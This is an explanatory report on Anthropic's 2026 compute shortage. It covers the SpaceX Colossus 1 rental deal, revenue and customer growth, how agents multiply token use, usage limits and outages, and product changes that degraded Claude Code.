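# Why Anthropic Needed the Colossus 1 Data Center: Its 2026 Compute Shortage and Revenue Surge

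## What did Anthropic agree to in May 2026?

On 6 May 2026, the AI company Anthropic announced that it would rent all the computing capacity, or "compute", of Colossus 1, a data center in Memphis, Tennessee, owned by Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX. In *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*, Anthropic said it would gain more than 300 megawatts of capacity, or over 220,000 Nvidia chips for building and running AI models, and expected access "within the month". It said the capacity would directly benefit subscribers to Claude Pro and Claude Max, the paid individual plans for its AI model Claude.

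Anthropic announced its computing deal with SpaceX at its developer conference in San Francisco. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said there that the deal was meant to raise usage limits for Pro and Max subscribers, according to Ars Technica's *Anthropic raises Claude Code usage limits, credits new deal with SpaceX* (2026). Higher limits took effect that day, before most of the new chips could have been in use. Neither company disclosed the price, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Signs Computing Deal With SpaceX to Meet AI Demand* (2026).

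The announcement covered only part of what Anthropic ended up renting. On 20 May SpaceX published its S-1, the document a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the public. It disclosed that SpaceX had signed agreements with Anthropic that month for capacity at both Colossus 1 and a newer site, Colossus 2, at $1.25 billion a month (quoted in Willison, 2026). By SpaceX's final prospectus of 12 June, the total had reached about 325,000 chips, roughly 100,000 more than Anthropic had announced (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). The published terms don't show whether the companies had settled the Colossus 2 part by 6 May or added it in the following two weeks.

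SpaceX wrote that capacity would ramp up through May and June, at a reduced fee, which qualifies the phrase "within the month". By the end of May, Anthropic did not yet have everything it was renting from SpaceX, but that schedule covers both sites, so Colossus 1 may well have been ready first.

### The companies and the data center

Amodei left OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, to start Anthropic in early 2021 (Brookhart, Huang and Patel, 2026, *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B*). Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter also commits it to a public purpose. It sells Claude subscriptions to individuals and organisations. Software developers pay by usage for its API, which lets their programs send work to the model. Its coding product, Claude Code, drove much of its growth in 2026.

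xAI, not SpaceX, built Colossus 1. Musk founded xAI, an AI company, in July 2023, and it competes with Anthropic through its model, Grok. xAI switched the machine on over the Labor Day weekend of 2024 to train Grok, Hetzner (2024) reported. Construction had taken a little over four months. *Colossus 1* (2026), a profile of the site by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI data centers, dates the start to 24 April 2024, when xAI began converting a former Electrolux building.

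SpaceX bought xAI on 2 February 2026 (Gerut, 2026, *Elon Musk's SpaceX buys xAI in stunning deal valued at $1.25 trillion*), and the combined company now uses the name SpaceXAI for its AI business. Musk wanted the merger to help him put data centers in space, according to *Elon Musk-owned SpaceX acquires his xAI* (Tamsut, 2026). The May agreement touches on that plan, as Anthropic "expressed interest" in developing several gigawatts of computing capacity in orbit with SpaceX. Neither company gave a date or a sum for this idea, and it does not affect the capacity Anthropic needed in 2026.

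Anthropic was renting from a competitor. Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth* notes that the competitor's owner had called Anthropic's AI "misanthropic and evil" earlier that year.

### What the chips do, and how Anthropic sells their work

The chips at Colossus 1 are GPUs (graphics processing units), which Nvidia first designed to draw images but which also suit the arithmetic inside AI models. AI companies use them for training, which builds a model using thousands of GPUs together over a long period, and for inference, which runs the finished model to answer users. A company has some freedom to schedule training, but inference has to happen when the customer asks, so a shortage of GPUs quickly causes slow service or refused requests.

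*Anthropic, SpaceXAI, and the New Compute Race in AI* (2026), an analysis by the market research firm IDC, described the Memphis capacity as serving both training and inference. Anthropic's statement points mainly to inference, since Pro and Max subscribers use finished models. But it doesn't rule out training, and a company that runs its models on several fleets of chips can move work between them.

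Models read and write text in tokens, short pieces that may be a whole word or part of one, and AI companies measure and bill usage by the token. An agent is a model that works through a task in steps, using tools and reading the results before deciding what to do next, so it uses many more tokens than a short question and answer. For example, when asked to fix a bug, an agent like Claude Code may open a dozen files, change some, run the tests, read the errors and try again, and each step sends more text through the model.

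Subscribers pay a fixed fee regardless of use, so Anthropic caps how much they can use. The most important cap here is Claude Code's five-hour limit, which restricts how much a subscriber can do in any five-hour window. For API customers, rate limits cap the number of tokens per minute. Anthropic can also vary the caps by time of day. *Claude March 2026 usage promotion* (Anthropic, 2026) offered subscribers double the usual five-hour allowance from 13 to 28 March, except between 8 a.m. and 2 p.m. Eastern time on weekdays. Excluding those six hours, the busiest of the day, suggests that Anthropic had few GPUs to spare then.

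Anthropic's revenue is reported both by quarter and as a run rate, which scales sales from a recent short period up to a year. Sales of $2.5 billion in one month, for example, give a run rate of $30 billion. Morningstar put Anthropic's run rate at above $30 billion at the time of the deal, compared with $9 billion at the end of 2025. Press reports collected in *Anthropic's S-1* (Smalera, 2026) put its revenue for the March quarter at about $4.8 billion, which would come to about $19 billion over four such quarters. Both figures can be right, because when sales grow this fast, a run rate based on the latest weeks far exceeds what the company has earned so far.

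### Why 300 megawatts means 220,000 GPUs

A megawatt is a unit of electrical power, and it may seem an odd way to describe computers. Data center companies use it because GPUs differ from one generation to the next, while the electricity a site can deliver sets a firm ceiling on how many of them can run. The two figures Anthropic published allow a simple check:

300 MW ÷ 220,000 GPUs = 300,000 kW ÷ 220,000 ≈ 1.4 kW per GPU

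Not all of that power reaches the GPU itself. Every server also contains ordinary processors, memory and storage, and the servers need network switches to exchange data. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a note on how the group calculates power demand, multiplies a chip's rated power by 1.82 to allow for this equipment. The ratio comes from Nvidia's specifications for servers with H100 chips, the most common type at Colossus 1. Applied to 1.4 kW per GPU, it implies roughly 750 watts for the chip and about 600 for the other equipment.

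Anthropic did not specify whether the 300 MW was IT power, which feeds the computing equipment, or facility power, which also covers cooling, lighting and electrical losses. Epoch AI puts facility power 20 to 50 percent above IT power across the sites it tracks. It presumes Anthropic meant IT power, and the power available per GPU supports that reading. If the 300 MW were facility power, then at the 1.4 ratio of facility to IT power that Epoch AI uses for a typical AI data center, each GPU and its surrounding equipment would have less than 1 kW. Epoch AI estimates that the first 100,000 H100s in Memphis needed about 1.39 kW each.

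Epoch AI's figures for the whole site are somewhat larger than Anthropic's, at 340 MW of IT power and computing capacity equal to 276,000 H100s. Part of the gap arises because Anthropic's "more than 300" and "over 220,000" are minimums. The rest arises because Anthropic counted physical chips, while Epoch AI measured computing speed. In a 2025 post quoted in TweakTown's *Elon Musk*, Musk said 230,000 GPUs were running at Colossus 1, including 30,000 newer GB200s. Epoch AI lists the other 200,000 as 150,000 H100s and 50,000 H200s. It converts the total into "H100-equivalents", the number of H100s needed to match the site's peak speed. Epoch AI's *Methodology* bases this comparison on 8-bit arithmetic, the kind most large training runs use. An H200 counts as one H100, but each GB200 counts as about two and a half, so the 30,000 GB200s add 76,000 to the 200,000.

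The newer chips also draw more electricity. Epoch AI added 62 MW for the 30,000 chips, which works out to about 2 kW each, including surrounding equipment. They still deliver about 1.7 times as much computing per megawatt as the older chips, so a site's power in megawatts is a good guide to its size but only a rough guide to how much computing it can do.

The 340 MW figure for Colossus 1 is an estimate. Epoch AI works from satellite images, cooling equipment, permits and company disclosures, and expects its power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80 percent of the time. For Colossus 1, that would mean a range of about 240 to 480 MW. The real uncertainty is probably smaller, because Epoch AI had Musk's chip count and considers estimates from known chip counts more reliable than those from cooling equipment. Musk owned the chips, so his count is not fully independent,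 but SpaceXAI's *New Compute Partnership with Anthropic* (2026) gives the same types of GPU and the same total of over 220,000, and nothing in the satellite record contradicts it.

Colossus 1 is a large site, but it accounts for only about 2 percent of the 15.7 gigawatts (GW), or 15,700 MW, of IT power across the 99 data centers in Epoch AI's survey. Epoch AI compares the demand of a site of more than 1,000 MW to that of a city the size of San Diego, so the Memphis site would draw about a third as much.

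### From March to November 2026

Anthropic made the agreement midway through a year in which it went from rationing subscribers' usage to filing for a stock market listing. All dates are in 2026.

- 13–28 March: Anthropic doubles five-hour usage limits, but only outside weekday peak hours.
- 6 May: Anthropic announces the Colossus 1 agreement, raises usage limits and ends the reduced limits it had applied to Claude Code at peak hours.
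- 20 May: SpaceX discloses the monthly price, which adds up to nearly $45 billion over three years by the count in Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026).
- 1 June: Anthropic submits a confidential draft of its S-1; the same day Fortune (2026) repeats a forecast of $10.9 billion in revenue for the June quarter and a first profitable quarter.
- 12 June: SpaceX's final prospectus puts the capacity for Anthropic at about 325,000 GPUs across the two Colossus sites.
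- 15 August: Lipschultz and Metz (2026) report that Anthropic is telling prospective investors its June-quarter revenue rose at least 14-fold in a year.
- 26 October: Anthropic publishes its S-1, with up to $120.5 billion promised to SpaceX and, as Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports, plans for data centers of its own.
- 2 November: Anthropic adds its September-quarter results, which Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, summarises as revenue of $17 billion, up from $11.6 billion in the June quarter, and an operating loss after one quarter of operating profit.

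Anthropic needed computing power urgently enough to go to a competitor for 300 MW in Memphis that it could have within weeks. Its 6 May announcement also listed agreements with Amazon and with Google and the chip designer Broadcom for up to 10 GW between them, more than thirty times as much. Axios' *Anthropic will get compute capacity from SpaceX* described a company struggling to meet developers' needs and imposing "aggressive rate caps" on them. Anthropic's revenue still more than doubled from the March quarter to the June quarter, even though it lacked the computing power it needed to serve its existing customers.

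## Why did demand for Claude rise so quickly?

Anthropic gained customers throughout 2025 and 2026, and many who had been asking Claude questions began giving it whole tasks, which take far more computing. In May 2026, the software developer Willison wrote in *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit* that coding agents and enterprise pricing together marked the point when AI companies started "making very real revenue".

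### Why an agent uses more tokens than a chat

A language model keeps no memory between requests, so to continue a conversation, the software has to send it everything written so far plus whatever is new. In a chat, the text is usually short, and the software sends a new request only when the user writes another message. An agent sends a new request after every action it takes, and the results of those actions can be long.

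Anthropic's *Maximizing the value of your Claude Code sessions*, a guide for users, traces one small job, in which a developer asks Claude Code to fix a failing test:

1. Claude Code sends the model the developer's message, along with general instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the project's own notes. The model asks to read the test file.
2. Claude Code adds the file to the conversation and sends all of it again. The model asks for the file that the test checks.
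3. Claude Code adds the second file and sends everything again. The model replies with an edit.
4. Claude Code makes the edit and sends everything again. The model asks to run the tests.
5. Claude Code runs them, adds the output and sends everything again. The tests pass, and the model writes a short summary.

The model has now read the test file four times in order to fix it once. On longer jobs the rereading takes over. If the first request contains S tokens, each step adds A tokens, and the job takes N requests, then:

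total input = N × S + A × N(N − 1) ÷ 2

If the first request in a job sends the model 20,000 tokens and each later request sends 2,000 more than the one before, a job of 30 requests sends 1.47 million tokens in total, and a job of 60 sends 4.74 million. Doubling the number of requests more than triples the total because the part that comes from the added tokens grows with the square of the number of requests.

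A job gets longer when the agent's first attempt fails, because the agent tries again and every later request includes the failed attempt. Vague instructions also make jobs longer, because the model has to search for the right files, and the wrong ones it reads stay in the conversation. Even a successful test run can print 400 lines that the model rereads at every later step.

The model's output costs the most per token. The model can read its input quickly, but it writes one token at a time, so a 200-token reply takes 200 runs of the model. Anthropic therefore charges about five times as much for output as for input. Output includes "thinking", the reasoning the model writes before it acts. According to Anthropic's 2026 documentation for Claude Code, this reasoning can reach tens of thousands of tokens in a single request.

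Developers can also leave Claude Code running unattended for hours or schedule tasks for it, and each scheduled task resends the full conversation. In the same documentation, Anthropic warns companies that one debugging session can use more tokens than a day of chat.

### What caching saves

Rereading would cost far more without prompt caching. When a request begins with exactly the same tokens as a recent one, the server can load its stored work on them instead of repeating it. Anthropic charges a tenth of the normal input price for text read from the cache. Storing new text there costs more than normal input, up to twice as much, but each token incurs that charge only once.

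Caching saves work only if nothing changes near the start of the conversation. If a developer switches to another model halfway through, the new model has to process everything from the beginning. Everything also has to be reprocessed once the cache expires, which happens after an hour's break for subscribers and, by default, after five minutes for API customers. Each rereading takes little computation with caching, but an agent rereads so much that the total is still substantial.

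### Several agents on one job

In a June 2025 post about Claude's research feature, Anthropic's engineers wrote that agents typically use about 4 times as many tokens as chats, and that systems of several agents use about 15 times as many as chats. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* finds that systems of several agents use 3.75 times as many tokens as single agents.

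In Anthropic's system, a lead agent split a question into parts and gave them to other agents, which searched at the same time. For example, when asked to name every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500 share index, the group found the answers, while a single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed. On Anthropic's internal test of research tasks, the group did 90.2 percent better than the single agent, which gave customers a good reason to pay for the extra tokens.

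According to Anthropic's 2026 documentation, "agent teams" in Claude Code use about 7 times as many tokens as an ordinary session when the teammates plan before changing anything. This isn't comparable with the multiplier of 15, which is relative to a chat, because an ordinary Claude Code session already involves one agent. Each teammate keeps its own copy of the conversation and uses tokens until it stops, so the total grows roughly in proportion to the size of the team.

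Teams of AI agents can grow very large. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a market research firm's profile of the company, describes a search of biological datasets in which about 950 Claude agents used 210 million tokens over 21 hours, an average of 10 million an hour. Anthropic reported the search in September 2026, after the agreement with SpaceX, so it shows where use was heading, not what had filled the GPUs by May.

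Extra agents don't always increase total compute use. Claude Code can give a job such as reading a long log file to a separate "subagent" that returns only its answer, so the main agent doesn't have to keep the log in its context for the rest of its work. For a small job, though, the subagent mostly adds to compute use, because it may have to read files that the main agent has already read.

### A developer's day in tokens

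The following example compares three ways of doing the same day's work. The numbers are illustrative, and they rest on these assumptions:

- The developer has ten jobs a day and starts a new conversation for each.
- By chat, a job takes five messages of 1,000 tokens each, including pasted code. Claude answers each in 500 tokens. Every conversation begins with 3,000 tokens of general instructions.
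- With one agent, a job takes 30 requests. The first contains 20,000 tokens. Each step then adds 2,000, of which Claude writes 400 and the tools return 1,600.
- With a team, four agents work on every job, and each does as much as the single agent would.
- The cache never expires during a job. New text costs the normal input price, cached text a tenth of it, and output five times as much.
- Prices are those that Sacra lists for Claude Opus 5.5, at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens.

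| Way of working | Tokens processed per day | Cost per day at API prices |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 375,000 | $1 |
| One agent | 14.8 million | $11 |
| Team of four agents | 59.3 million | $44 |

For the single agent, each job sends the model 1.47 million tokens of input, as in the formula above, and the model writes 12,000 tokens of output. Only 78,000 of the input tokens are new, and the other 1.39 million come from the cache. Expressed in tokens at the normal input price, a job costs:

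78,000 + (1,392,000 × 0.1) + (12,000 × 5) = 277,200

Ten such jobs come to 2.77 million tokens at $4 per million, or about $11. Without caching, the same day would cost about $61.

The result is close to what companies pay. Anthropic says Claude Code costs an average of about $13 per developer per active day, and less than $30 for 90 percent of users. If storing text in the cache cost the maximum of twice the input price, the example would come to about $14. Using Anthropic's multiplier of 7 for agent teams, instead of the 4 assumed here, would raise the team's daily use to 104 million tokens and its daily cost to $78.

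The agent in the example processes 40 times as many tokens as a chat, whereas Anthropic's multiplier is 4. Much of the gap comes from counting text again each time the model rereads it. If each piece of text is counted only once, the agent uses about 7.5 times as many tokens as the chat. The length of the job also matters, because Anthropic's multiplier is an average over real use in 2025, when agents could not work alone for as long. The agent costs 11 times as much as the chat, and cost is probably the best guide to the load on the GPUs, since Anthropic bases its token prices on the processing time that each kind of token needs.

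### More customers

Demand could have grown because Anthropic had more customers, because each customer used Claude more, or because each task took more tokens. The evidence is strongest for the first two.

In September 2025 Anthropic (2025) reported that it had more than 300,000 business customers and that the number of accounts with a run rate above $100,000 had grown nearly sevenfold in a year. According to Sacra's account of the amended S-1, more than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 in the twelve months to 30 September 2026. Together they brought in $26.1 billion, or 74 percent of revenue, and the rest came from about 40 million smaller customers.

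These figures imply an average of about $2.2 million for each large customer and about $230 for each small one, which is close to the price of a year of Claude Pro at $20 a month. The number of large customers therefore matters much more to Anthropic than the total number of customers. The top five customers accounted for about 25 percent of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, although their share fell to 21 percent in the September quarter as revenue from other customers grew.

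The count of 11,900 leaves out some companies that were already spending heavily, because it includes only revenue credited to Anthropic over twelve months, whereas the 2025 figure used the run rate. A company that started paying $40,000 a month in August 2026 would have had a run rate of $480,000 by September, but only $80,000 of revenue to count. An analyst quoted in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, who used run rates, said more than 1,000 customers were spending over $1 million a year as of April 2026.

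Companies could also start buying Claude quickly, because a business that already bought cloud services from Amazon, Google or Microsoft could add it without taking on a new supplier. Online marketplaces run by those three companies brought in 48 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic's IPO* (Lorica, 2026).

### Claude Code and the new models

Anthropic opened Claude Code to the general public in May 2025. In its February 2026 funding announcement, Anthropic (2026) reported that the product's run-rate revenue was over $2.5 billion, more than double the figure at the start of the year. Weekly users had also doubled since 1 January, and business subscriptions had quadrupled. Anthropic cited an outside estimate that Claude Code was writing 4 percent of all public code changes on GitHub, the largest code-sharing site, which was double its share a month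 earlier.

Revenue and weekly users grew at nearly the same rate in those six weeks, so revenue per user can't have changed much. The early surge in Claude Code came mostly from new users rather than heavier use by existing ones.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and Opus 4.6 in early February 2026. The doubling in users came after the first release and overlapped with the second, which suggests that better models attracted people, though the timing alone doesn't prove it. Later revenue figures also support this explanation. Lorica found in the S-1 that models released in the six months before September 2026 brought in more than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the September quarter. Customers moved to new models quickly, but part of that revenue replaced what they had been spending on older ones.

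Demand also seems to have weakened when rivals caught up. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) linked the slower growth of the September quarter to a period when Claude compared poorly with competing models, though he noted that some people blamed the season instead.

Coding suited this kind of growth particularly well because, as Lorica points out, companies may build more software when it becomes cheaper to produce. By contrast, an insurer that processes claims faster doesn't receive more of them. Lorica also warns that developers have adopted AI with unusual enthusiasm, so their demand may be a poor guide to demand in other professions.

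### More use by each customer

Anthropic reported net revenue retention of about 900 percent, which means that existing customers, as a group, were spending about nine times as much as they had a year earlier.

By a rough calculation, higher spending by existing customers could explain about two-thirds of the growth. Anthropic's revenue was $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, 13 times as much as the $2.5 billion it made in the same months of 2025. If the 2025 customers spent nine times as much in 2026, they would have paid about $23 billion of that total, and new customers would have paid the rest. This split is approximate because the retention figure may cover a different period or group of customers. Many existing customers had also started small, as Lorica notes, which makes a ninefold rise easier to reach.

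A company can spend nine times as much on Claude because more of its staff use it or because each of them uses it more. Anthropic's budget guidance gives some idea of the second effect. In mid-2025, *Manage costs effectively* put the average cost of Claude Code at $6 per developer per day and about $50 to $60 a month. The 2026 documentation gives $13 per active day and $150 to $250 a month. The monthly cost rose faster than the daily cost, so developers were probably using Claude Code on more days as well as more each day.

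Part of the increase may instead come from developers switching models. The monthly figure for 2025 assumed Sonnet 4, a mid-range model, but by 2026 many developers were using the more expensive Opus models. Switching to larger models also raises demand for GPUs, because a larger model needs more computation for each token.

### More tokens for each task

The third source of growth is the hardest to measure. The analyst in Morningstar's interview described customers as deploying more agents to complete more steps and using more tokens on each task. Anthropic's multipliers show how large that effect could be, but measuring its actual size would require the average number of tokens per task over time, which Anthropic hasn't published.

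Multi-agent use is a plausible cause of the shortage, but no published figure shows how much of Anthropic's computing load came from several agents working together. Agent teams were probably a small part of the load from Claude Code, because the feature is off by default. But Claude Code often starts subagents on its own, and API customers can build their own multi-agent systems.

Revenue growth probably understates the growth in token usage later in the year. Anthropic estimated that price cuts lowered its revenue by about $600 million between the June and September quarters, according to Sacra. Without the cuts, the same usage would have increased revenue by about 52 percent over that period instead of 47 percent.

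### Why metered use brought in most of the money

Enterprise customers who pay for what they use brought in about $13.1 billion, or roughly 80 percent, of Anthropic's $16.28 billion in revenue for the first half of 2026, according to Kahn (2026) in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. For the first nine months, Sacra puts consumption revenue at $26.3 billion, or 79 percent of the total, and subscription revenue at $6.9 billion.

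When customers pay by the token, Anthropic earns more as they use Claude more. The developer in the example above would pay $11 a day instead of $1 after switching from chat to an agent, so Anthropic's revenue would rise without a new customer. With a subscription, Anthropic would receive the same fee either way. Twenty days of the agent's work would cost about $222 at API prices, compared with $20 a month for Claude Pro and $100 or $200 for Claude Max.

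After a subscriber has paid, each token they use takes up Anthropic's computing power without adding revenue, which is why subscriptions have usage limits. Subscriptions and usage-based pricing overlap, however. Subscribers who reach a limit can move to a more expensive plan or buy extra usage, and Anthropic's self-service enterprise plan charges a fee per person plus API rates for usage.

Subscription revenue also grew, to about $3.7 billion in the September quarter (the nine-month figure minus the half-year figure), more than the $3.2 billion for the whole first half. Subscribers' share of revenue rose from about 20 to about 22 percent. The September quarter was the first full quarter after Anthropic raised its usage limits, but the figures don't show whether the higher limits caused the growth.

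Metered bills can also drive customers away. Kahn found in the S-1 that many of Anthropic's contracts let customers cut their use or leave with little or no notice. In June, Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) described corporate America as entering a phase of "sticker shock" over AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told CNBC that concern about cost was "the most fair criticism of AI so far". Anthropic's revenue kept rising in the following months, so any cuts by existing customers were smaller than the growth elsewhere.

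### Customers who broke the rules

Some of the demand came from customers who broke Anthropic's usage policy or commercial terms. Anthropic estimated in its S-1 that the money it earned from these customers before restricting them or cutting them off made up 5 to 7 percent of its revenue between January and September 2026 (reported in van Ess, 2026, *How to analyze 1,503,894 words in 22 minutes*).

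Van Ess calculated that the sum was at least $814 million, using only first-half revenue because Anthropic had not yet filed its September-quarter results. With those results included, 5 to 7 percent comes to $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) notes that Anthropic kept the same range in its amended filing and did not divide it by quarter. It is therefore impossible to tell how much of this use fell in the spring, when GPUs were scarcest.

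Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), up from 1.45 million in the previous six months by its January count. Bans are a poor measure of computing use, because a banned account may have used Claude for months or hardly at all.

Stricter enforcement would not have solved the shortage. If these customers' share of GPU use matched their share of revenue, removing all of them would have freed 5 to 7 percent of the capacity Anthropic used to serve customers. Revenue rose about 144 percent between the March and June quarters, and if GPU load grew at the same pace, new demand would have used up the freed capacity in about a week.

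## How did the shortage affect people who used Claude?

In the spring of 2026, many people who used Claude hit their usage limits sooner, saw frequent errors and complained that its answers had got worse. Anthropic had tightened the limits to manage demand. The errors and weaker answers had several causes, and more GPUs would have fixed only some of them.

### How Anthropic limits use

Since 28 August 2025, subscribers have had a weekly limit in addition to the five-hour one. In an email to subscribers, reproduced in *Claude Code weekly rate limits*, Anthropic estimated that the change would affect fewer than 5 percent of them. It said some people were straining the system by sharing or reselling accounts, or by running Claude day and night in the background.

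The five-hour limit spreads out heavy use, which helps Anthropic when too many people want GPUs at once. The weekly limit does little to reduce demand in any particular hour, but it caps how much computing Anthropic has to supply for one monthly fee.

API customers pay for every token, but Anthropic limits their use too, partly to "manage capacity", according to its developer guide *Rate limits*. Each customer has separate maximums for requests, input tokens and output tokens per minute. The allowance refills continuously, and a program that exceeds it gets an error, usually with a time to wait before trying again. Text read from the cache doesn't count toward the input limit, so a customer with a limit of 2 million input tokens per minute can send 10 million if 80 percent of them come from the cache.

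### What Anthropic changed in March and April

Anthropic first offered bonus usage during off-peak hours, from 13 to 28 March. Free, Pro, Max and Team users were eligible, but Enterprise users were not. The extra usage did not count toward weekly limits.

Before the promotion ended, Anthropic made work on the free, Pro and Max plans use up the five-hour allowance faster during the busiest hours, 5 to 11 a.m. Pacific time on weekdays. Weekly limits stayed the same. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported on 27 March that Anthropic had explained the change only after days of complaints, in a thread on X by Thariq Shihipar, a member of its technical staff. Shihipar estimated that about 7 percent of users would hit limits they wouldn't have hit before. Pro subscribers would be affected most, while only about 2 percent of people on Max 20x, the $200 plan, would see a real difference.

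For example, suppose a developer normally uses up the allowance in four hours, and peak-hour use counts one and a half times as much (a figure chosen only for illustration). If the developer starts at 8 a.m. Eastern time, the allowance runs out at 10:40 instead of noon, and the next window doesn't open until 1 p.m. The Register's *Anthropic tweaks timed usage limits to discourage Claude demand during peak hours* calls the limits "opaque", and subscribers had to work out the effect from how quickly they ran out.

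On 4 April Anthropic stopped letting Pro and Max subscribers use their allowances in OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent that can run all day on a user's own computer. It planned to extend the rule to all similar third-party tools within weeks. Subscribers could still connect OpenClaw to Claude if they paid for the usage separately. According to TechRadar's *Bad news Claude users* (2026), Anthropic told subscribers by email that these tools put "an outsized strain on our systems". It offered them a credit worth one month's subscription. OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, who had joined OpenAI in February, accused Anthropic of copying OpenClaw's popular features and then locking out open source, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic cuts Claude subscribers off from OpenClaw in cost crackdown* (2026).

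On 14 April the news site The Information reported that Anthropic had also moved Claude Enterprise, its plan for large companies, to usage-based pricing. Companies had been paying up to $200 a month per user, with a set amount of usage included. Under the new plan they paid $20 a month per user plus the cost of all usage, according to Digital Today's summary of the report. A software licensing consultant estimated that costs for heavy users could double or triple. Anthropic told Gizmodo that it had introduced this pricing in November 2025. By February, according to its support page, the pricing applied to all new Enterprise customers. Some older customers kept their "seat-based" plans, which had a fixed price per user.

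*Is Claude Code going to cost $100/month?* (Willison, 2026) reported on 22 April that Anthropic's pricing page no longer included Claude Code in the $20 Pro plan. New customers would apparently need a Max plan, which cost at least $100 a month. Amol Avasare, Anthropic's head of growth, described the change as a test on about 2 percent of new individual sign-ups. Willison doubted this at first, because everyone he asked could see the new page. Anthropic restored the old page within hours, and Avasare said changing it for everyone had been a mistake. Existing subscribers kept their access throughout.

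### Why moving work to quiet hours helped only for a while

Alderson (2026) points out in *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab* that Anthropic's busiest hours came when people in Europe and the Americas were at work at the same time. Anthropic needs enough GPUs for those hours, and some of them may be mostly idle for the rest of the day. If users move some of their work to the quiet hours, the same GPUs can serve more people.

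Moving work to quiet hours helps only while those hours have spare capacity. For example, if Anthropic's GPUs could do 100 units of work an hour, and customers wanted 120 units in each of the six peak hours and 70 in each of the other 18, the GPUs would fall short by 120 units over the peak. Spreading those units across the quiet hours would raise the load there from 70 to about 77 units an hour, and Anthropic could serve everyone.

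If demand grows by 25 percent, customers will want 150 units an hour at the peak and 87.5 at other times, or 2,475 units a day. The GPUs can do only 2,400 a day, so some customers will go without, whatever hours they choose. At the rate Anthropic's revenue grew between the March and June quarters, demand would rise by 25 percent in a little over three weeks.

The quiet hours had less spare capacity than in this example, because developers were leaving agents to run overnight and Anthropic could use idle GPUs for training. The March promotion probably added work as well as moving it to quieter hours, since it gave people a larger allowance. Alderson argues that with demand growing so fast, a company eventually has to ration usage further.

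### Errors and outages

More GPUs help with failures caused by too many requests arriving at once, but not with a programming mistake that breaks the login page. When a user gets a rate limit error, the service is working and rejects the request by design.

Anthropic's public status page gave each service's uptime, the share of time it was working, over the 90 days to 31 March (Anthropic, 2026). Uptime was little better over the 90 days to 10 June, most of which came before the new capacity arrived (Anthropic, 2026). The hours of downtime below are calculated from those percentages.

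| Service | Uptime to 31 March | Downtime | Uptime to 10 June | Downtime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude website and apps | 98.89% | 24 hours | 98.82% | 25 hours |
| Claude API | 99.04% | 21 hours | 99.17% | 18 hours |
| Claude Code | 99.27% | 16 hours | 99.02% | 21 hours |

By comparison, the three largest cloud companies averaged about 99.97 percent uptime in 2024, according to figures in Runtime's *All gas, no brakes = crashes*. At that rate, a service would be down for about 40 minutes in 90 days.

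Some customers left. David Hsu, founder of the software company Retool, told the Wall Street Journal that he preferred Anthropic's model but had switched to OpenAI because "Anthropic just goes down all the time", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic manager hints that Pro and Max plans are outgrown*. The hardware site ServeTheHome wrote in *Anthropic Signs SpaceX Colossus 1 Data Center to Boost Capacity* (2026) that it liked the newest Opus model but had moved the upkeep of one of its software tools to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, after repeated errors.

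Anthropic's log for 17 to 31 March lists 24 incidents, most without a cause, so it is hard to tell how many of these failures came from a lack of GPUs. At least one was clearly a software fault, when a new release of the desktop app stopped showing replies to some messages. Logins also failed several times, which suggests a cause other than a GPU shortage. The longest disruption to the models came on 27 March, when Opus 4.6 returned errors for more than six hours and the mid-range model, Sonnet 4.6, failed for part of that time. Two incidents on 17 March affected only free users at first. Anthropic may have been protecting paying customers from a shortage, but it didn't give that reason in the log.

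If a lack of GPUs caused the incidents, they should have been more frequent when more people were working. Nine of the 24 incidents began, or first appeared in the log, during the weekday hours that Anthropic treated as peak. Those hours made up less than a fifth of the period, so about twice as many incidents began then as would have if they had been spread evenly over time. This fits a shortage, but the sample is small, and heavy use also exposes software faults sooner.

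Fast growth can break software as well as use up GPUs. An engineering executive at OpenAI told Runtime that the main challenge was "the rate at which things are growing, not the aggregate scale". A program that distributes requests among a few thousand servers may fail when it has to handle three times as many, even if every server works. But The Information attributed Anthropic's falling uptime to server capacity that had not kept pace with demand. Alderson reported that in early March some of Anthropic's staff blamed growth that was "genuinely hard to forecast". Software failures probably caused some incidents, and insufficient server capacity caused others.

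### Why Claude's answers got worse

Complaints about quality centred on Claude Code. The most detailed was an analysis that appears to be by Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD. Its main finding, according to *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026), was that between late February and early March, Claude went from reading several files before making a change to editing almost at once. It also made more mistakes and needed more correction. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, replied that she had probably misread part of the data, because Anthropic had only stopped displaying the model's full reasoning.

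On 23 April Anthropic acknowledged in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* that Claude Code had got worse. It traced the complaints to three changes in its products and said that the API was unaffected.

- **4 March:** Anthropic lowered the default "effort" setting in Claude Code from high to medium, so the model reasoned less before acting. At high effort it sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.
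- **26 March:** Anthropic tried to make it cheaper to resume a session after an hour's break, by deleting the model's old reasoning once. Because of a bug, the program deleted it again at every later turn, and Claude forgot why it had made its earlier choices. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April.
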